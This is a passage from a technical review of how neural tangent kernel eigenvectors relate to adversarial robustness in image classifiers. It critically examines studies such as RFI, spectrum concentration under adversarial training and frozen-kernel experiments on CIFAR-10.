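where $f_0$ is the initial network. Adversarial training therefore becomes ordinary training in which example $i$ has the extra weight $g_i$. If these weights stay constant and the network's output starts at zero, the prediction is

$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)^{\top}\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,G\,t}\big)Y$$

where $G$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights. At intermediate times, unequal weights mix the eigenvectors, so this can give classifiers that neither deleting features nor stopping ordinary training early would produce. As $t$ goes to infinity, the exponential vanishes whatever the weights are, and the prediction becomes that of ordinary training. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting.

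The explanation depends heavily on the simplified attack. Once the network fits a training example exactly, the gradient of the squared error is zero and the attack stops, whereas an attack that used its full bound would continue. In the four-point example with a bound of 0.2, the worst-case squared errors add up to 4.84 for the full prediction but 1.44 for $0.5x_1$ alone. Training that minimized the worst-case error would therefore not end at the ordinary solution.

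Fu and Wang's practical method, Adv-NTK, avoids degeneration by directly optimizing the matrix that adversarial training adds to the formula. They report that on real datasets, it gave infinitely wide networks robustness comparable to that of finite networks. A fixed kernel can therefore support some robustness if one accounts for attacks when choosing how to combine its functions. This doesn't contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, which concerns specially constructed data.

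### Removing directions from a trained network

Singh and colleagues applied the idea of deletion to finished networks of the kind people use in practice. Their method, Robust Feature Inference (RFI), changes only the output layer. Write the network as $\beta^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of penultimate-layer activations and column $\beta_c$ of the matrix $\beta$ holds the output weights for class $c$. The method has five steps:

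1. Compute the matrix $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_j\phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^{\top}$ over the training images.
2. Find its eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.
3. For each class, give every eigenvector the score $s_c(u_i)=\lambda_i(\beta_c^{\top}u_i)^2$.
4. Keep the $K$ eigenvectors with the highest scores for each class, and put all of them together in a matrix $\tilde U$. The default for $K$ is the number of classes.
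5. Replace the output weights $\beta$ by their projection $\tilde U\tilde U^{\top}\beta$.

The new weights have the same dimensions as the old ones, so the network runs as fast as before. For CIFAR-10, the method keeps between 10 and 100 directions, depending on how much the classes' lists overlap.

The table gives results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 before and after RFI. The PGD attacks target the model being tested. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability.

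| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ bound 8/255 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ bound 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% | 0.39% → 9.73% |
| Standard, on robustified images | 78.69% → 78.75% | 1.30% → 7.01% | 9.63% → 11.00% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% | 54.61% → 55.03% |
| TRADES | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% | 59.87% → 61.27% |

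RFI did not make the standard network robust. Its accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack rose by 3.33 points but stayed below the 10% that guessing would give, and its clean accuracy fell by 6.75 points. Networks that were already robust gained between one and two points under this attack and lost almost no clean accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, on a larger network that Yair Carmon and others had trained adversarially with extra data. With RFI, robust accuracy rose from 59.53% to 60.72%. This gain is doubtful. AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so the combined score can't be higher than the score for any single attack on the same images. But one attack alone reduced the RFI version to 60.21%. If that figure is right, the gain is at most 0.68 points. For a stronger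 published model, the AutoAttack score fell from 67.31% to 67.29% with RFI at the default $K$.

### Can the score find brittle directions?

The RFI score equals the paper's measure of how informative a direction is, because the attack penalty in the underlying bound is the same for every direction. RFI can therefore remove brittle directions only when they are also uninformative. In the texture example, the score is 1 for texture and 0 for brightness, so RFI would keep texture, which is brittle, and discard brightness, which is stable. To identify brittle directions, a score would have to include how far an attack can move the activations along each direction. Goh's formula includes this for linear models, and Tsilivis and Kempe measured something similar by attacking each NTK feature separately.

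Singh and colleagues also argue that early stopping could replicate RFI, because a network learns directions with high scores first. But their formula for learning speed, which is behind Proposition 5.1, depends only on the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, so the network would learn a direction with a large eigenvalue and a low score early, even though RFI would discard it.

The small gains probably come from removing directions that clean predictions hardly use. Late in training, the penultimate activations for each class tend to gather around a single point, and Singh and colleagues found that the eigenvalues drop sharply after the tenth. The directions after the tenth add little to clean accuracy but give an attacker more ways to change the output. However, deleting them does not change the earlier layers, so a small change in the pixels can still move the activations from one class's cluster towards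 another's.

Applying RFI one layer earlier lowered the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network from 42.20% to 36.06%. The theory behind the method assumes that the output is a linear function of the features, which is no longer true at that layer.

### How reliable are the measured gains?

To check that RFI did not merely make attacks harder to compute, Singh and colleagues created adversarial examples on each version of a network and tested them on the other. They repeated the test after temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's output scores by one constant to make its confidence more accurate. The table gives robust accuracy for the PGD-trained ResNet18 with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255.

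| Model under attack | Examples made on the original | Examples made on the RFI version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 42.20% | 34.80% |
| RFI version | 46.02% | 43.29% |
| Original, temperature-scaled | 42.96% | 42.85% |
| RFI version, temperature-scaled | 41.38% | 50.08% |

An attack computed on the target model should lower its accuracy at least as much as one transferred from another model. For the original network it lowered accuracy less, so PGD missed many of the perturbations that fool the network, and the network's true robust accuracy is at most 34.80%. The gap was much larger for a network trained with a different attack loss, which had 40.01% accuracy under an attack computed on it and 3.92% under adversarial examples from its RFI version. Singh and colleagues take these results as evidence that RFI strengthens the model. The results also mean that the "before" figures in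 the main comparison are too high.

After temperature scaling, the RFI version has the same problem. Its accuracy is 50.08% under its own attack, about seven points above the original's, but only 41.38% on adversarial examples transferred from the original. Dividing all the class scores by the same constant can't change which class scores highest, so it can't change a network's true robustness. The apparent seven-point gain must therefore come from a weaker attack. Each of these accuracies is only an upper limit on true robustness, so measuring how much RFI helps would require a stronger attack on both versions.

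## Does the picture hold when a network learns its own features?

The link between large eigenvalues and robustness comes from infinitely wide networks, whose kernels stay fixed during training. In a practical network the eigenvectors change, so the trained model has different features, and the robustness scores measured on the fixed kernel don't apply to them.

### Which eigenvectors exist before training?

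In the small network that Lin trained to add numbers modulo 29, the first block of eigenvectors matched periodic functions of the two input numbers, and the second matched periodic functions of their sum and difference. The first block exists before training because part of the kernel is the inner product of the two inputs, which is zero unless the two pairs of numbers share a number in the same position. Adding a constant to every number leaves the kernel nearly unchanged, and a matrix with this symmetry has periodic functions as its eigenvectors. The second block has to be learned. It overlaps little with the functions of the sum at the start, and the overlap grows fastest around when the network begins to get unseen sums right. The initial eigenvectors would therefore show how the network represents the two numbers but not how it represents the answer.

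Lin also trained a small transformer on the same task. Networks of this kind use only a few frequencies, and the random starting weights determine which ones. In a run where the network used two frequencies, the relevant functions of the sum form a four-dimensional space. The span of the five leading eigenvectors of the kernel for the output weights contained almost all of this space, with a score of 3.97 out of 4, compared with 0.14 for random directions. An infinite-width kernel is the same for every random start, so it can't show which frequencies a particular network will use.

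Image classifiers have no such list of known features to check against. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a kernel computed after a few epochs may describe the trained network better than the infinite-width kernel does, since the network's kernel stabilizes early in both ordinary and adversarial training.

### Does adversarial training favour the top of the spectrum?

Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes for 200 epochs. They did this once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training, using 20 steps of PGD and a bound of 8/255. The batches held 250 images, and they followed the empirical NTK on the first batch throughout. To measure how much of the kernel lies at the top of its spectrum, they computed

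$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^2}$$

which is the share of the squared eigenvalues that belongs to the largest 20. Under PGD training this share rose well above its level under ordinary training and stayed there. They published curves rather than percentages. On MNIST, training against one-step FGSM pushed the share below that of ordinary training. They connect this with catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones.

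Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that an adversarially trained kernel depends more on the most robust features. This needs two assumptions, and both are doubtful.

A feature with a larger eigenvalue does not necessarily have more influence on the prediction, because in kernel regression run to convergence, the eigenvalue cancels on the training inputs. In the four-point example, the robust feature's eigenvalue accounts for 99.999% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, yet an attack still flips every prediction. Squaring also lets a single eigenvalue dominate the sum. Of the three eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues reported for handwritten digits, the first accounts for over 99.9% of the sum of squares, and its eigenvector is almost constant across the images. A higher top-20 share could come largely from one such pattern, which does little to separate the classes.

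The other assumption is that the top features of a learned kernel are robust. Tsilivis and Kempe had shown this tendency for fixed kernels, as they note when they make the assumption. They did not attack the individual features of the trained network's kernel, so it is a guess that those features are robust.

Their measurements of rotation make the guess harder to rely on. They treated each kernel matrix as one long list of numbers and computed the angle between the current kernel and the initial one:

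$$\theta_t=\arccos\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Theta_t\Theta_0^{\top})}{\|\Theta_t\|_F\,\|\Theta_0\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Under adversarial training, the part of the kernel belonging to the top 20 eigenvalues rotated about as much as the whole. Under ordinary training it rotated less than the whole. They take this as a sign that adversarial training changes the robust features more than ordinary training does. But the more the top features change, the less one can infer about them from tests on a kernel that never moved.

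The angle also can't distinguish a change in eigenvectors from a change in eigenvalues. Multiplying the second input of the four-point network by 20, as before, changes only an eigenvalue, but the formula gives a rotation of 53 degrees.

Another difficulty is that adversarial training evaluates the kernel on the attacked batch, so the two concentration curves differ because the images have changed as well as the weights.

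### An apparent conflict over the spectrum

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, summarized the spectrum in another way. They computed the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

which is 1 if a single eigenvalue is nonzero and $n$ if all $n$ are equal. In ResNet18 networks trained for 100 epochs, the adversarially trained kernel had the higher effective rank. Its eigenvalues were more evenly spread, which sounds like the opposite of greater concentration at the top.

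The two findings can both be true. For example, a kernel for 500 images with 40 equal eigenvalues and 460 zeros has an effective rank of 40, and its top 20 eigenvalues hold half of the squared mass. A kernel with 20 eigenvalues of 10 and 480 eigenvalues of 1 has a much higher effective rank, about 345, yet its top 20 hold 81% of the squared mass. The long tail of small eigenvalues raises the effective rank but adds little to the squared mass. The two studies also used different networks and attack bounds, so it isn't clear whether their spectra disagreed.

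Effective rank was also a poor sign of robustness. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained ResNet18 for 200 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. For the first 100 epochs, they saw the same ordering as Loo and colleagues. After that, ordinary training, FGSM training and PGD training all gave similar effective ranks, although only PGD training makes a network reliably robust. A variant of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting gave a lower effective rank than the other three.

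### Can a classifier inherit robustness from a kernel?

The more informative experiment by Loo and colleagues tests a learned kernel by building a new classifier on it. In the first stage they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 100 epochs, with or without adversarial examples. They then froze the kernel at the weights $w_0$ reached at that point, and in the second stage trained only the linear function

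$$f(x)=(w-w_0)^{\top}\,\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$$

for another 100 epochs. This function is zero at the start of the second stage, so the first network's own predictions play no part. The first stage can affect the result only through the gradients $\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$, which define the kernel. (They also froze the running averages in the network's normalization layers, which would otherwise have changed the gradients.)

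The table gives average accuracies over three runs, with PGD attacks of up to 4/255. Each cell shows clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

| Source of the frozen kernel | Second stage on clean images | Second stage with adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 34.11%, 0.00% | 10.46%, 6.27% |
| Ordinary training, 100 epochs | 85.06%, 41.41% | 84.85%, 76.15% |
| Adversarial training, 100 epochs | 79.65%, 55.46% | 81.23%, 57.50% |

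Ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.58% clean and 51.77% robust accuracy. Using the adversarially trained kernel, a classifier trained only on clean images did slightly better. Its robust accuracy rose to 62.09% with a kernel taken after only about 10 epochs of adversarial training. When attacks were bounded by 8/255, the classifier trained on clean images had 49.15% robust accuracy, compared with 35.80% for ordinary adversarial training.

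The untrained kernel, which serves as a control, gave no robustness under the same clean second stage, so linear training alone isn't the source. If the scores are right, the robustness comes from how the first stage changed the gradients, and the final fit can then be robust even when it uses only clean images. In that case, adversarial training would work mainly by changing which features are available.

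Even the kernel from ordinary training gave 41.41% robust accuracy, though this varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of 9.75 points. The ordinary network itself had essentially no robust accuracy, so its kernel apparently contains robust features that the network barely uses in its predictions.

Loo and colleagues explain this by timing. With squared error, the equation for training from the first section gives

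$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\eta\int_0^T\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big)\,dt$$

The trained network's prediction adds up contributions from every moment of training, each determined by the kernel at that moment and weighted by the remaining errors. The kernel becomes more robust during training, but by about epoch 30 the network has fitted nearly all the training data, so the errors are small and the early, fragile kernels have already supplied most of the prediction. Fitting a new classifier from zero on the late kernel removes the early kernels' contribution. RFI instead keeps the finished network's output weights and only projects them, which may be one reason it did so little for an ordinary ResNet18.

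In a fixed kernel, training fits the robust features first and the brittle ones later, but in ResNet18 the early kernels seem to be the fragile ones. The first result concerns how fast training fits fixed features and the second concerns how the features themselves change, so both could hold in a network that learns its features. Still, it is not safe to conclude that robust features are learned first outside the kernel regime.

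The experiment also doesn't show where in the spectrum the robust features lie, because the second stage used the whole kernel. To connect the result with the fixed-kernel measurements, one would have to restrict the second stage to the leading eigenvectors and check whether the robustness remained.

### How far to trust the inherited robustness

Loo and colleagues point out that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against linearized ones. In a ReLU network, the gradient with respect to a weight can jump when a neuron switches on or off. The second-stage classifier is a weighted sum of these gradients, so its output can jump too. PGD follows the local slope, which doesn't show where the jumps are, so it may miss perturbations that would fool the classifier. PGD did reduce the untrained kernel's classifier to 0% accuracy, so it can work here, but the robust accuracies in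 the table are upper limits.

Two of their other results fit this worry, though both have other explanations. They took the network after 10 epochs of adversarial training, subtracted its output, and trained all the weights normally on clean images instead of freezing the kernel. Robust accuracy was about 45%, compared with 62% with the kernel frozen. The kernel hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 to the starting kernel. Changes this small by cosine similarity may still destroy robust features, because the measure depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues and can miss large changes among the rest. Or PGD may work better against an ordinary network than against the frozen-kernel classifier.

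Loo and colleagues also made adversarial examples on the second-stage classifiers and tried them on the fully trained network. These worked much less well than examples made on ordinary or partly trained networks. They suggest that the two kinds of classifier use different features, but weak attacks on the second-stage classifiers would produce the same result. Testing the ordinary network's adversarial examples on the second-stage classifiers would help to distinguish these explanations. If those examples fooled the second-stage classifiers more often than PGD did, that would show that the PGD attack was weak.

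Adversarial examples from the untrained kernel didn't transfer to the trained networks at all. This is evidence against using initial kernels to predict the weak points of practical networks, as the training-free attack does. But it isn't a decisive test of that attack, because the kernel came from one random draw of weights in a finite network, and a classifier with 34% accuracy has learned little that an attack could exploit.

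The 76.15% figure needs the most caution. It comes from adversarial training on top of the ordinary network's kernel, and it beats every other method in the study by a wide margin, including the same procedure on the adversarially trained kernel. Loo and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for this result. Tsilivis and Kempe ran a related test. They switched to a linearized network either at the start of adversarial training, after 25 epochs, or after 50, and then continued adversarial training. The earlier they switched, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Both studies therefore support the weaker claim that a learned kernel is a better basis for robustness than an initial one.

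### What the learned eigenvectors look like

Loo and colleagues also made a pair of synthetic images for each eigenvector $v_i$ of a kernel computed on 500 training images. They first computed the weighted sum of the training images' gradients, $\sum_j v_{i,j}\,\nabla_w f(x_j;w_0)$. They then searched for one input whose gradient pointed as nearly as possible in the same direction as this sum, and another whose gradient pointed as nearly as possible in the opposite direction. For $f$ they used the network's output for the class "dog", and they found that other classes gave similar images.

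Before training, the images for the network's top four eigenvectors looked like noise. After ordinary training, they showed hints of object outlines but were still hard to interpret. After adversarial training, they clearly resembled objects from different classes. Loo and colleagues see this as support for feature purification, Allen-Zhu and Li's idea that adversarial training cleans up existing features.

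The study gives no accuracy for any single eigenvector, with or without an attack, so a recognizable picture doesn't establish how robust a feature is. The search for an image may also work better on an adversarially trained network because such a network responds more smoothly to its input. If so, even a fragile feature might produce a recognizable picture.

### Eigenvectors as a way to find features

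More recent work uses the empirical NTK to find out what a network has learned, with encouraging results. To compare eigenvectors with principal components in Gemma-3-270M, Lin computed the 25 leading eigenvectors at each of 18 layers for 1,024 short passages. For each of 14 grammatical properties of the next word, Lin picked the best eigenvector on half the passages and tested it on the other half. The score was the probability that the eigenvector ranks a random passage with the property above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance.

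The eigenvectors scored higher than the principal components on 13 of the 14 properties, including nouns (0.994 against 0.964) and plurals (0.799 against 0.718). The exception was third-person words, where the eigenvectors scored 0.841 and the principal components 0.859. Most of the margins are modest, and Lin describes the evidence as correlational. Nobody has shown that changing a network along one of these eigenvectors changes its behaviour in the expected way.

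Lin did not test robustness. The usual test would be hard to apply to text, which consists of separate tokens and has no direct equivalent of shifting every pixel by 8/255.

*Adversarial Attacks as Near-Zero Eigenvalues in the Empirical Kernel of Neural Networks* proves that, for trained networks that fit their training data exactly and under mild conditions on the architecture, adversarial examples are inputs that produce kernel eigenvalues close to zero. In experiments on fully connected and convolutional networks, two standard attacks shifted the distribution of eigenvalues towards zero. This fits the general idea that small eigenvalues are associated with fragility. But the paper characterizes the attacked inputs and doesn't establish which of the network's features predict the label, or which of those survive an attack.

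No one seems to have repeated Tsilivis and Kempe's single-feature test on the kernel of a trained image classifier, so the trend they found in fixed kernels is untested in learned ones.
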